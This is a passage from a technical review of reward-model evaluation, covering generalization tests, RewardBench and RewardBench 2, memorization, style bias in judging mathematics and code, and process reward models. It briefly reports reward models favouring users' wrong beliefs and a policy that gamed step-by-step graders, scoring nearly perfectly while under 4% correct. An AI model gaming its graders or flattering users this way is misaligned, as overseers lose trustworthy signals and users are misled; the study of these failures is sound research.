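Clymer and colleagues repeated the tests on backbones of 3, 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. Accuracy on the extreme shifts rose with size, and faster than the predictability rule's accuracy did. Average accuracy on the probes did not improve. Larger reward models also shared more of their mistakes with the predictability rule, so they were not gradually learning to ignore what they had in common with it.

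Results from small models were still informative about large ones. Across all 69 shifts, the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy correlated at 0.74 with that of the 3-billion model, 0.90 with the 7-billion model and 0.95 with the 13-billion model. This is useful for developers who want to test a training method with less compute, but the models span only a factor of ten in size.

Small changes to the data often mattered more than size. Replacing 6 of the 650 source examples with target examples greatly raised accuracy on the probe about users' mistakes. Accuracy on the length probe was much harder to raise. The model kept scoring short responses higher even when 10% of its training examples contradicted that rule, and it may have memorized the exceptions.

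### Mass Mean Shift and the other tuning methods

Clymer and colleagues chose 15 of the 69 shifts to form the GENIES benchmark, selecting varied ones on which ordinary fine-tuning generalized poorly. They used the benchmark to compare LoRA with methods that read an answer from the backbone's internal activations.

The most successful was Mass Mean Shift. It runs the backbone on the good and bad responses in the source data and records the output of each attention head (one of the many small units in each layer that combine information from different words) at the last token. It keeps the 48 heads whose outputs best separate good from bad. For each head k it computes a direction

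v_k = average output for good responses − average output for bad responses.

To compare two new responses, the method takes the difference between their outputs at each head and measures its cosine similarity with v_k, which is positive if the two point broadly the same way. If the average similarity over the 48 heads is positive, the method ranks the first response higher. The backbone doesn't change.

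| Method | What it uses | Differential elicitation on GENIES | Accuracy when trained and tested on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass Mean Shift | Attention-head directions from labelled pairs | 12% | 86% |
| Linear artificial tomography | Directions in whole hidden states | 9% | 84% |
| Contrastive representation arithmetic | The model's "yes" and "no" to whether a response follows the instruction, with labels | 9% | 85% |
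| Contrast-consistent search | The same "yes" and "no", without labels | 4% | 53% |
| LoRA | Small trained changes to the weights | 4% | 94% |
| Few-shot prompting | Five source examples, then the more predictable response | 1% | 61% |
| Prompt tuning | Trained vectors placed before the prompt | −1% | 84% |
| Guessing | Nothing | −1% | 50% |

A method that matched tuning on the target everywhere would reach the ceiling of about 48%. A developer choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked LoRA, which was the most accurate method on familiar data but far from the best on new data. Mass Mean Shift was also somewhat better calibrated. But even Mass Mean Shift was close to or below chance on 6 of the 15 shifts, which suggests that the direction it finds often has little to do with following instructions.

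Mass Mean Shift's lead over LoRA is also less solid than the averages suggest. The benchmark's shifts were chosen partly because LoRA did badly on them, which puts LoRA at a disadvantage. A large part of the gap also comes from the length probe, where LoRA scored 0% and Mass Mean Shift 63%. Guessing scored 52% on that probe, because the predictability rule was wrong on nearly every pair. Averaging the results for individual shifts gives about 15% for Mass Mean Shift and 8% for LoRA, slightly higher than the headline figures. Without the length probe, the averages are 11% and 9%. Across all the extreme shifts, the two methods tied at 7%.

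Researchers have since found similar limits to internal directions in newer language models, though not in reward models. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that directions learned from one kind of true and false statement in Llama-3.3-70B carried over well to other kinds, but failed to detect lies told to please a user. A direction trained on all the kinds together worked for all of them. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that directions transfer partly between arithmetic and factual recall, but fail on harder tasks.

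### Similar probes on newer reward models

LLaMA-30B is an old backbone, and 650 pairs is a tiny training set. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the whole probe set on reward models from 2025 or 2026, and the reward offers seem to have no modern equivalent. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) includes requests for wrong answers to science questions, but it tests small language models that write answers, not reward models that score them. There is good recent evidence on agreement with a user's mistake.

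Fein and colleagues took multiple-choice questions on which a reward model gave the correct answer the highest score, then added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The reward models favored the user's answer on 24% to 63% of these questions. OpenAssistant's old DeBERTa model did worst, at 63%, and a recent 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI reached 58%. Two Skywork models with the same training procedure scored 43% with 0.6 billion parameters and 24% with 8 billion, so size may help, but the Allen Institute model shows that it isn't enough.

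Some of these errors have causes other than deference. When the user suggested the correct answer, the smaller Skywork model still ranked 16% of the questions wrongly, so changing the prompt was enough to change some of its rankings. The Allen Institute's model made almost no such errors, so agreement with the user is the likely cause of its 58%. Fein and colleagues tried to remove a direction for agreement from the reward models' activations, but they couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other harm.

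Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used full written responses instead of answer options. For each factual question with a user's false belief attached, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N selection chose more endorsements as N grew, while on the others it chose fewer. Some of the 30% to 40% may reflect missing knowledge, because they didn't remove questions that the reward models got wrong even without the user's belief.

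They also offer an explanation for sycophancy other than predictability. Under the Bradley-Terry formula with unlimited data, endorsements score higher on average than corrections exactly when the average log-odds of annotators choosing the endorsement over the correction are positive. A reward model can then be sycophantic because it learned its training data well. This could apply to public reward models trained on human choices, but it is a less likely explanation for the LLaMA models, whose source data were mostly ordinary instructions and exam questions.

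Newer reward models also don't reliably judge whether a response follows its instruction. In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) collected 842 instructions with several requirements each and had people check every response that no script could check. They count one response as better than another only if it meets every requirement the other meets and at least one more. No dedicated reward model reached a rank correlation of 0.2 with these judgments, compared with 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro acting as a judge and 0.76 for people. Leaving ties aside, a correlation of 0.2 corresponds to ordering about 60% of pairs correctly. A single language model wrote all the responses to each instruction, so the reward models couldn't rank them by recognizing which model wrote them.

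## Leading reward models retested on new prompts

Developers usually choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark. RewardBench was the first benchmark for reward models, and its successor, RewardBench 2, tests many of the same models on new prompts.

### The original RewardBench and its ceiling

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) assembled 2,985 preference pairs in four sections. Chat pairs a good answer to an open-ended request with a clearly worse one. In most of Chat Hard, the rejected response reads well but answers a slightly different prompt. Safety covers refusals, and Reasoning pairs correct mathematics or code with versions that contain an error. ArmoRM, an eight-billion-parameter model, led in 2024 with 96.9% on Chat, 76.8% on Chat Hard, 92.2% on Safety and 97.3% on Reasoning. A year later, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu,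 Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reported 97.8% overall for its best model.

Many of the pairs were easy. In one Chat subset, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the good responses and Alpaca 7B, a small early model, wrote the bad ones. In the mathematics pairs, people wrote the correct solutions and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a reward model could tell them apart by style. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) adds that the benchmark favours reward models trained on preferences generated by GPT-4.

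Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to over 90%, results on seven newer benchmarks didn't consistently improve.

### RewardBench 2 and its scores

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 from 1,865 prompts. About 70% are unreleased questions that people had typed to a chatbot, and the researchers checked that none overlapped with twenty common evaluations of language models. There are six domains:

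- Factuality tests whether the reward model notices false statements, often deep inside a long answer.
- Precise instruction following adds a checkable constraint, such as answering without the letter u. Only one of the four responses obeys it.
- Math covers questions from school geometry to college calculus.
- Safety tests whether the reward model prefers an appropriate refusal. Its prompts come from an existing dataset.
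- Focus offers one relevant answer and three that respond to slightly altered prompts.
- Ties asks questions with several right answers, such as a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if every right answer outscores every wrong one, by more than the right answers differ among themselves.

The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores. The table combines results from Liu, Zeng and colleagues with those from Malik and colleagues, all in percent.

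| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Factuality | Instructions | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B (40M pairs) | 97.8 | 86.5 | 87.9 | 67.8 | 83.1 | 97.3 | 99.2 | 83.9 |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.2 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| INF-ORM Llama 70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 | 86.2 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B v0.2 | 94.3 | 75.3 | 76.7 | 37.5 | 67.2 | 96.9 | 91.7 | 81.8 |
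| LDL-Reward Gemma 27B | 95.0 | 72.5 | 75.6 | 35.0 | 64.5 | 92.2 | 91.3 | 76.3 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3 0.6B | 85.2 | 61.3 | 58.2 | 40.0 | 71.6 | 84.4 | 79.4 | 34.0 |

Malik and colleagues put the average drop at about 20 points. ArmoRM fell from about 90% to 66.5%.

General language models used as judges have since scored higher. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 91.1% for Gemini 3 Flash on RewardBench 2, only three or four points below the models' scores on the original RewardBench. However, it also reports 79.7% for an older Skywork model for which Liu, Zeng and colleagues report 71.8%, so its procedure may be more lenient.

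Scoring rules vary between papers. *Open Rubric System* (2026) counts a win only if the good response beats all the others, while *Voting with the Graph* (2025) counts each of the three comparisons separately. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties domain and sets aside 100 prompts from each of the others.

### Format, prompts and content as causes of the drop

The second test used four responses instead of two, prompts that developers had not tuned on, and harder content.

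The effect of the format is the easiest to estimate. In the comparison by Liu, Zeng and colleagues, eight well-known public reward models averaged 92.6% on RewardBench and 70.1% on RewardBench 2. If scores are normally distributed, a pairwise accuracy of 92.6% becomes about 83% when the good response has to beat three bad ones, so the format would explain roughly 10 points of the 23-point drop. Scoring the same responses as separate pairs, as *Voting with the Graph* does, would measure the effect directly.

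Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models, tuned for practical use or for exploration. Four of them used the same backbone, Tulu 3 8B SFT, and the same preference data, the Tulu mix. These four averaged 78.6% on RewardBench and 59.7% on RewardBench 2. The change in format alone would be expected to lower their score to 59%, so it could account for the whole drop. The public models lost 13 points more than the format would explain, and this extra loss seems specific to models that scored very high on RewardBench.

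One possible reason is tuning. If developers keep whichever version of a model scores best on a fixed set of prompts, some of its advantage will be specific to those prompts. Malik and colleagues suspect something similar, because scores on the two benchmarks correlated less closely for outside models than for their own. But harder content could produce the same pattern. If RewardBench 2 requires a skill that nearly all reward models lack, the models with the highest earlier scores can fall the furthest. Separating the two explanations would require testing models on new prompts with responses generated by the old method, and nobody seems to have published such a test.

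The evidence that content matters is firmer. Focus and precise instruction following both use new human prompts and offer one good response among four, yet INF-ORM scored 90.3% on Focus and 41.9% on instruction following. Neither the format nor the newness of the prompts can explain that gap. By the same conversion, 41.9% corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 66%, so the model would do badly on these instructions in the old format too.

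Training data also affects which content is hard for a reward model. Among reward models built on Tulu 3 8B SFT, one trained on the Tulu mix scored 74.3% on Factuality and 71.3% on Focus. Another, trained on the Skywork mix, a smaller collection curated to score well on existing benchmarks, scored 62.9% on Factuality and 93.7% on Focus. Training on both mixes kept most of the benefit of each, with scores of 73.3% and 88.9%.

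### Benchmark scores and downstream results

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-N results by having 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each prompt. The prompts came from seven evaluations covering mathematics, code, factual questions and instruction following. The models' average benchmark scores correlated with their average best-of-N results at 0.87. Scores in the benchmark's Factuality domain were the most predictive, and scores in its Math domain were especially informative about results in mathematics and code.

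The correlation is this high partly because the reward models varied so much in quality. The researchers published individual scores for 17 of them, and the correlation is about 0.65 among the 14 that remain after excluding three trained on deliberately reversed preferences. Scores on the old and new RewardBench correlate at 0.97 across all 17, so the old test would also have separated the good models from the bad ones. The researchers chose a fairly weak model to write the responses, because stronger models were right so often that the reward models had few wrong responses to reject.

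The benchmark predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. The researchers used each of the 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training. The table leaves out the three reward models trained on reversed preferences.

| Reward model's backbone and data | Models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 average | Policy after training |
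|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, with the Tulu mix | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B, Skywork mix only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The Llama-based reward models were the best at selecting responses and the worst at training the policy, which they barely improved. Across the 14 models, the correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the score of the policy trained with it is about −0.7.

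Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu models descend from the same pretrained model, but this didn't prevent the poor results. The training prompts also seem to matter, since the reward models trained only on Skywork data did worse than others with the same backbone. The evidence on backbones comes from one policy and three Llama-based reward models, and it doesn't show why the mismatch is harmful. The researchers advise developers to apply a leading model's training recipe to their own backbone instead of downloading the model.

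### What reward models memorize

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) examines memorization of training data using two datasets of human preferences. In PRISM, about 1,400 people rated responses from 21 language models. In the English part of Community Alignment, about 770 people chose among four responses from a single Llama model.

For each dataset, they trained 25 reward models on overlapping subsets, using the one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-1B as the backbone. Each person's preference pairs appeared in 20 of the subsets and were missing from the other five. For each pair, the researchers computed

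counterfactual memorization = average P(correct order) from the 20 models that saw the pair − average P(correct order) from the 5 that did not.

P(correct order) is the Bradley-Terry probability that the chosen response is better. If the models trained on a pair average 0.90 and the others average 0.40, the pair's memorization is 0.50, and the models rank it correctly only because they trained on it. If the averages are 0.95 and 0.90, memorization is 0.05, and the models mostly rank the pair correctly because of what they learned elsewhere.

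The researchers then described each response with 84 features, such as its length and emotional tone, and added information about the users and about the models that wrote the responses. They used a small neural network to predict memorization from the differences within each pair, and a standard attribution method to estimate how much each feature contributed. The network explained 39% of the variation in memorization on PRISM and 33% on Community Alignment.

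The reward models memorized easy pairs, in which people clearly preferred one response. When the PRISM ratings of two responses were further apart, the models were much more confident on seen pairs but only slightly more confident on unseen ones, except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this wasteful because they think a good reward model should memorize the exceptions and handle obvious cases by general rules. The training loss for PRISM used the rating gap, which may have contributed to the result, but a similar pattern appeared in Community Alignment, where the loss did not use the gap.

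In PRISM, the identity of the model that wrote each response mattered most. The reward models learned to favour the style of certain language models, roughly the ones that people rated highest. When someone preferred a response from a less popular model, reward models did moderately worse if they had seen the pair before and much worse if they hadn't.

In Community Alignment, pairs from people with at most a secondary education had high memorization, although the reward models never saw anyone's education level. The researchers found no difference in these people's English or choice of topics. Nearly all of these people had joined in a second round of recruitment, so the researchers think the reward models picked up traces of how the dataset was collected. Since that round sought people with less education, the data can't fully separate the effect of education from that of data collection.

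The reward models tended to prefer longer, more complex responses on unseen pairs, and they had to memorize cases where people preferred the shorter response. They also favoured responses that did what the user asked, and ranked unseen pairs much less accurately when the preferred response was a refusal.

Some of these shortcuts would help on the old RewardBench. For example, a reward model that prefers the style of stronger language models can rank GPT-4 Turbo's responses above Alpaca 7B's on style alone. That preference can't help with precise instruction following in RewardBench 2, because one model wrote all four responses to each prompt. Most leading reward models score below 50% in that domain. However, Malik and colleagues built some Factuality questions with responses from several models and others with responses from only one, and found no clear difference in difficulty. Model identity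 is therefore unlikely to explain the lower scores in every domain.

Verhoeven and colleagues didn't test their reward models on either benchmark, so we can't tell from their results how much of the drop comes from memorization. Their models were also much weaker than the leading ones, with accuracies of 63% on PRISM and 69% on Community Alignment. The researchers trained them for three passes through the data, although accuracy on held-out pairs was best after one, and the extra passes probably increased memorization. A check with a three-billion-parameter backbone gave similar results, but the Skywork-V2 models learned from at least 26 million curated pairs and might rely on different shortcuts.

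Verhoeven and colleagues cite RewardBench 2 as evidence that scores fall when a benchmark excludes prompts similar to those in training data. But Malik and colleagues, who created RewardBench 2, checked its prompts for overlap with evaluations of language models, not with the reward models' training data. They also changed the format and content.

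## Chat reward models judging mathematics and code

A reward model can learn to rank chat responses well without having to check a calculation. Developers still use such models to judge mathematics and code, and for some time benchmarks showed little sign of a problem. Several general reward models scored above 95% on the mathematics pairs in the original RewardBench.

### One correct solution against nine wrong ones

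*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of this success to a difference in style between the correct solutions, written by people, and the wrong ones, written by GPT-4. People's solutions tend to be shorter and less detailed because they skip steps.

The researchers built their own benchmark, RewardMATH, from the same competition problems. GPT-4 rewrote the correct solutions, which removed the human shorthand, and a pool of 14 language models supplied nine wrong solutions per problem. A reward model succeeds on a problem only if it scores the correct solution above all nine wrong ones, so random guessing succeeds 10% of the time. The table uses results collected in *AceMath* (2024), an Nvidia project that trained its own mathematics reward models. The last column gives a rough pairwise accuracy calculated from each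 RewardMATH result, assuming as before that the reward models' scores are normally distributed.

| Reward model | RewardBench mathematics | RewardMATH | RewardMATH as pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B | 98.7% | 20.5% | 64% |
| Skywork-Reward Llama 8B | 96.9% | 22.2% | 66% |
| InternLM2 20B | 95.1% | 34.0% | 76% |
| InternLM2 7B | 94.9% | 37.3% | 78% |
| AceMath 7B (mathematics) | 92.6% | 57.8% | 89% |
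| Qwen2.5-Math 72B (mathematics) | 96.0% | 68.5% | 93% |
| AceMath 72B (mathematics) | 97.1% | 68.9% | 93% |

The harder format explains little of the fall. If ArmoRM ranked 98.7% of pairs correctly, it should still rank a correct solution above nine wrong ones about 92% of the time. Its actual result corresponds to ranking about 64% of pairs correctly, close to the 59% that Razin and colleagues found for reward models trained on a small set of chat pairs. The models in the upper half of the table also weren't trained only on chat data. According to *AceMath*, half of the Skywork model's training data was mathematics.

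RewardMATH also has a style problem, but it works in the opposite direction. In *Confidence as a Reward*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tried choosing the solution that was most predictable to a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. This rule picked the correct solution only 2% of the time, far below the 10% expected from guessing, so the rewritten correct solutions must differ systematically from the wrong ones. A reward model that scores predictable text higher, as the LLaMA models of Clymer and colleagues did, would therefore do worse than guessing. Two small public reward models scored 5% and 7%, also below chance. The old test probably overrated general reward models, but RewardMATH probably underrates some of them.

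### Subtle errors in three styles

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) controlled the style of the answers directly. GPT-4o wrote several answers to each mathematics or coding problem, and an answer key or a set of tests identified one correct and one wrong answer. GPT-4o then produced three versions of each of these two answers: a concise one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with headings, lists and other formatting. Pairing every correct version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per problem.

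One of the coding problems asks for a function that rounds a number to the closest integer. If the number is exactly halfway between two integers, the function must round away from zero, so 14.5 becomes 15. The concise correct answer is one sentence and a few lines of code that check for the halfway case, add 0.5 to a positive number (or subtract 0.5 from a negative one) and drop the fraction. The polished wrong answer has a numbered list of steps, a comment above each line of code and a false claim that Python's built-in rounding function rounds halves away from zero. Python rounds halves to the nearest even integer, so this code returns 14 for 14.5.

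Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of 0.4 for a correct answer and 1.0 for a polished one. A correct but unpolished answer scores 0.4, and a polished wrong answer scores 1.0. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the model assigns a 65% probability to the wrong answer being better. If both answers are polished, the scores are 1.4 and 1.0, and the model assigns a 60% probability to the correct one. If only the correct answer is polished, the gap is 1.4 and that probability rises to 80%. The model's sensitivity to correctness is the same in all three cases, but its accuracy would be 0% on a benchmark containing only the first case and 100% on one containing only the second or third.

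Real reward models behaved much like this. The table shows pairwise accuracy when the correct answer has the more elaborate style, when the styles match, and when the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

| Reward model | Mathematics: correct / same / wrong | Code: correct / same / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward Llama 8B | 88% / 66% / 28% | 76% / 57% / 31% |
| Nemotron 340B | 76% / 60% / 43% | 69% / 61% / 49% |
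| InternLM2 7B | 75% / 72% / 67% | 76% / 50% / 23% |
| Tulu 13B, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 88% / 51% / 14% | 84% / 51% / 16% |

The Tulu model is the closest to a pure chat reward model, and its results are consistent with scoring only presentation. When two answers have the same style, its accuracy is close to chance. InternLM2's results are more surprising, because style barely affects its judgments of mathematics but dominates its judgments of code. A reward model can therefore rely on style as a shortcut in one subject and hardly at all in another.

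Even when the two answers matched in style, no model in the comparison scored above 72% on mathematics or 61% on code, so the best models still missed many errors. In these pairs, the extra detail in the longer answer doesn't indicate which answer is correct, though preferring it is somewhat reasonable because a detailed solution shows more of the work.

### Removing or changing the question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested whether reward models can detect that a well-reasoned solution answers the wrong question. They left each solution unchanged but deleted the question, replaced it with one from another problem, or changed its numbers. The reward models were trained on mathematics rather than chat, so they should have been better at this than most.

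The results are clearest for Llama 3.2 1B, a small policy that solved an average of 24.8% of the problems across four test sets without any selection. When an eight-billion-parameter outcome reward model picked the best of eight solutions, the average rose to 35.2%. When the reward model was given the solutions without the question, the average was still 32.2%, so about 70% of the gain remained. When the question was replaced with one from another problem, the average fell to 24.0%.

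Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, not whether it follows from the question. Their evidence supports only part of this. A written solution usually repeats the important numbers and states the goal, so even a careful judge could check much of it without the question. Replacing the question with a different one does not reveal a defect either, because none of the eight solutions answers the new question and a perfect judge would have no reason to prefer any of them. Changing the numbers in the question altered the scores more than deleting the question did, as one would expect of a model that compares the solution with the question.

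The experiment shows that most of the useful information came from the solution, as it did from the summaries in LeVine and colleagues' translation experiment. This becomes dangerous when a policy can learn to write coherent nonsense. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), a policy trained against step-by-step mathematics graders earned nearly perfect scores while getting less than 4% of the mathematics right.

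### General reward models on code in 2026

Reward models have since become much better at recognizing working code. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) tested dozens of them on about 8,900 pairs of programs in eight programming languages. Each pair tests one of five criteria: functional correctness, execution speed, memory use, readability, or security. Some pairs come from programming contests and existing collections of bugs. Others come from commits (recorded changes to a project's code) and consist of the same file before and after the change. Several language models had to agree on the purpose of each change, and a language model then wrote an instruction to go with it.

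| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 87% | 65% | 72% | 75% | 75% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 88% | 67% | 77% | 75% | 78% |
| AceMath 72B (mathematics) | 85% | 62% | 53% | 59% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B (mathematics) | 80% | 56% | 57% | 57% | 55% |
| Themis-RM-8B (code) | 92% | 84% | 92% | 86% | 93% |

Paul and colleagues call existing reward models largely unusable for criteria other than correctness and say the models often score at random. This is fair for the mathematics-trained models but too harsh for Skywork and Athene, two general models that rank at least three quarters of the security pairs correctly. Both are weakest at judging speed.

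A reward model apparently has to be trained on examples of faster and slower code before its score reflects the difference. The weak results on speed don't seem to come from a weak backbone. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork and Themis models both start from Qwen3, yet Themis is 19 points more accurate on speed and 18 on security. Size also helps little with speed. From the 0.6-billion to the 8-billion Skywork model, accuracy rose from 79% to 87% on correctness but only from 63% to 65% on speed. When the researchers trained their own 8-billion model on correctness pairs alone, it reached 90% on correctness but 59% on speed.

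The Themis models have an advantage on this benchmark because their training data includes contest programs and commits that the researchers collected with the same procedure, though the commits came from other projects and earlier dates. The models' lead could be smaller on unfamiliar code.

The two general models, Skywork and Athene, also differ widely in how well they rank large sets of solutions, although their pairwise accuracies on correctness are within a point of each other. In another test, each reward model ranked 40 solutions to a contest problem. Skywork placed a fully correct solution in its top ten about 91% of the time and Athene only 25% to 29%, depending on the programming language. Pairwise accuracy is therefore a poor guide for a developer who wants to select from many samples.

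### From contest problems to real commits

The 87% and 88% on correctness are averages over different kinds of code. HumanEvalPack consists of short exercises into which people inserted bugs by hand, and both general models rank about 99% of these pairs correctly. On bug fixes from real commits, Skywork falls to 77%, Athene falls to 80%, and AceMath 72B falls from 99% to 58%.

Real code is harder to judge partly because a file usually depends on other parts of the project that the reward model isn't given, and whether a change is right may depend on them. The labels are also less certain, since nobody ran tests on most of these pairs and the instructions were written after the changes. But uncertain labels can't explain all of the drop in accuracy, because Themis-RM-8B ranks 89% of the same pairs correctly. They also can't explain why AceMath's accuracy drops about twice as much as that of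 the general models.

Training on mathematics helps with code mainly when the code resembles a mathematics problem. In one set of 37 pairs of Python solutions, the worse solution passes most but not all of its tests. Qwen2.5-Math 72B ranked 30 of these pairs correctly, compared with 21 for Athene and 14 for Skywork. The set is too small for exact comparisons, but the 16-pair gap between Qwen and Skywork is unlikely to be chance. Mathematics training may make a model better at spotting a missed case in an algorithm but teach it very little about how developers maintain software.

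### Programming languages absent from the preference data

Paul and colleagues also trained versions of their eight-billion-parameter model on 50,000 preference pairs from one language or from all eight. The accuracies cover all five criteria.

| Training pairs | C | C++ | Go | Java | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight languages | 85% | 84% | 88% | 87% | 84% | 85% |
| Python only | 72% | 70% | 73% | 74% | 83% | 86% |
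| Java only | 80% | 80% | 75% | 88% | 82% | 81% |

The numbers are best compared within a column, because the mix of criteria differs between languages. C++ in particular has many pairs about speed, so a low number there may only mean that the pairs are hard.

The Python-trained model loses almost nothing on JavaScript but 13 to 15 points on C, C++, Go and Java. Python and JavaScript are dynamically typed, so programmers don't have to declare what kind of value each variable holds. The other four languages are statically typed. The Java-trained model does better than the Python-trained one on all four, as we'd expect if typing mattered. But it loses 13 points on Go and only 1.5 on JavaScript and 4 on Python, so typing can't be the whole explanation.

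The researchers describe the differences between languages as small, which is hard to reconcile with a Python-trained model whose scores range from 70% to 86%, though even its worst results are well above chance. The backbone had probably seen plenty of code in all eight languages during pretraining. The experiment therefore tests whether a preference transfers between known languages, and doesn't show whether it would transfer to a language the backbone had hardly seen.

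### Solving a problem and judging a solution

These results have two competing explanations. Judging correctness may depend on the backbone's ability to solve the problem, in which case better solvers should make better judges. Or reward models may mostly score the form of an answer, and seem to judge correctness well only when answers with good form also tend to be correct.

The main evidence for a link with solving comes from Du and colleagues. They didn't train a reward model for this test. Instead, they gave a language model the problem and a finished solution, and used the probability that it assigned to the final answer as the score:

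score = average of P(answer token | problem, reasoning, earlier answer tokens).

If the reasoning leads to 12 but the solution ends with 15, a model that can follow the reasoning will give 15 a low probability. The researchers applied this to eight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The models' accuracy on RewardMATH had a correlation of 0.83 with their scores on MATH, the dataset that RewardMATH's problems come from.

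With only eight models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.3 to 0.97 by the usual formula. Part of the result is also built into the method, because a model that would reach the right answer tends to give that answer a high probability. The result shows that a model's ability to solve problems can be used to judge answers, but not that an ordinary reward model uses it this way.

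Another result in the same study suggests that ordinary reward model training can fail to draw on the backbone's ability. With its answer probability as the score and no further training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picked the correct solution on RewardMATH 27% of the time. The researchers then sampled solutions from it, labelled them correct or incorrect, and trained on them in two ways. Direct preference optimization, with the answer probability still serving as the score, raised accuracy to 36%. A conventional reward model trained on the same data and the same backbone scored 7%, which is worse than guessing. The backbone's ability hadn't changed, so the scalar score must have reflected something else. This may have been style, since the training solutions all came from Qwen while the correct solutions on RewardMATH were GPT-4's rewrites.

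The explanation based on form also has trouble with the recent results on code. In HumanEvalPack, the wrong program is the correct one with a small bug, so the two look nearly identical and form can't explain the 99% accuracy. Familiarity might, since these exercises are old and widely copied. The 77% to 80% on commits is a better estimate of accuracy on code, and form could still matter there. When Paul and colleagues used pairs of programs altered with tricks meant to fool a judge, Skywork's accuracy was only 57% and Athene's about 53%.

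The two explanations are therefore compatible. A reward model has little basis for judging a solution if its backbone can't solve the problem, which probably explains why accuracy on correctness rises with size. The preference pairs determine whether the score reflects the backbone's ability to solve problems.

### When tests and answer keys are enough

The rounding problem doesn't need a reward model, because the code can be run. The polished answer returns 14 for 14.5, however well it is formatted. Mathematics problems with a short final answer can similarly be checked against an answer key, and *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) treats such rule-based rewards as an alternative to outcome and process reward models. When a reliable check exists and only correctness matters, a learned judge mostly adds errors.

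Even without an answer key, a developer can sample several solutions and take the most common final answer. General reward models have had trouble beating this majority vote. In *AceMath*, voting among eight solutions was right 65.0% of the time across seven test sets, while picking with four general reward models from InternLM and Skywork was right 61.3% to 62.8% of the time. AceMath 72B, a specialized reward model, reached 69.5%. Du and colleagues found that general reward models' scores were more useful for weighting the votes than for choosing the single highest-scoring solution. On one test set, weighted voting got 79.2%, plain voting 78.2%, and choosing the highest score 72.2%.

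Automatic checks can be wrong, however. An answer checker may reject 0.5 because the key has 1/2, and *AceMath* reports that such mistakes can put correct solutions among the training examples labeled wrong. Tests cover only the inputs someone thought to include. The wrong rounding code would pass a test suite whose only halfway cases were 13.5 and 15.5, because rounding either number to the nearest even integer also rounds it away from zero.

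Much real code can't be judged by running tests. Paul and colleagues point out that test-based rewards need code that runs on its own, while most code in actual projects depends on other files or libraries. Language models can write missing tests, but those tests are often brittle or wrong. Speed can be measured by running the program, though the timings are noisy unless the environment is tightly controlled. Automatic security scanners look for known patterns and miss weaknesses that depend on the surrounding system. No test can determine whether code is readable, or whether a mathematical proof written in ordinary prose is correct, since such a proof has no final answer to compare with a key. A learned judge is most useful in these cases, but its mistakes are also hardest to detect in them.

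## Step-checking models trained on mathematics, used on harder problems and other fields

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so it can reject a derivation that reaches the right answer by a wrong argument, which checking only the final answer would miss. Developers have trained most of these models on mathematics, where step labels are cheaper to collect than in law or medicine. They want to use the models on problems harder than the training problems and in subjects with no step labels.

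### From step scores to a vote

Software usually splits the solution into steps at blank lines, and for each step the process reward model outputs a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the step is correct. To compare whole solutions, a developer has to combine the step scores into one number. For a solution with step scores p1, …, pk, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, consider three ways:

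minimum = the smallest of p1, …, pk

last = pk

average = (p1 + … + pk) / k.

Taking the minimum step score rates a solution by its weakest step, while taking the average lets many good steps outweigh a bad one. Using the last step's score works only if the model takes the earlier steps into account when it scores that step.

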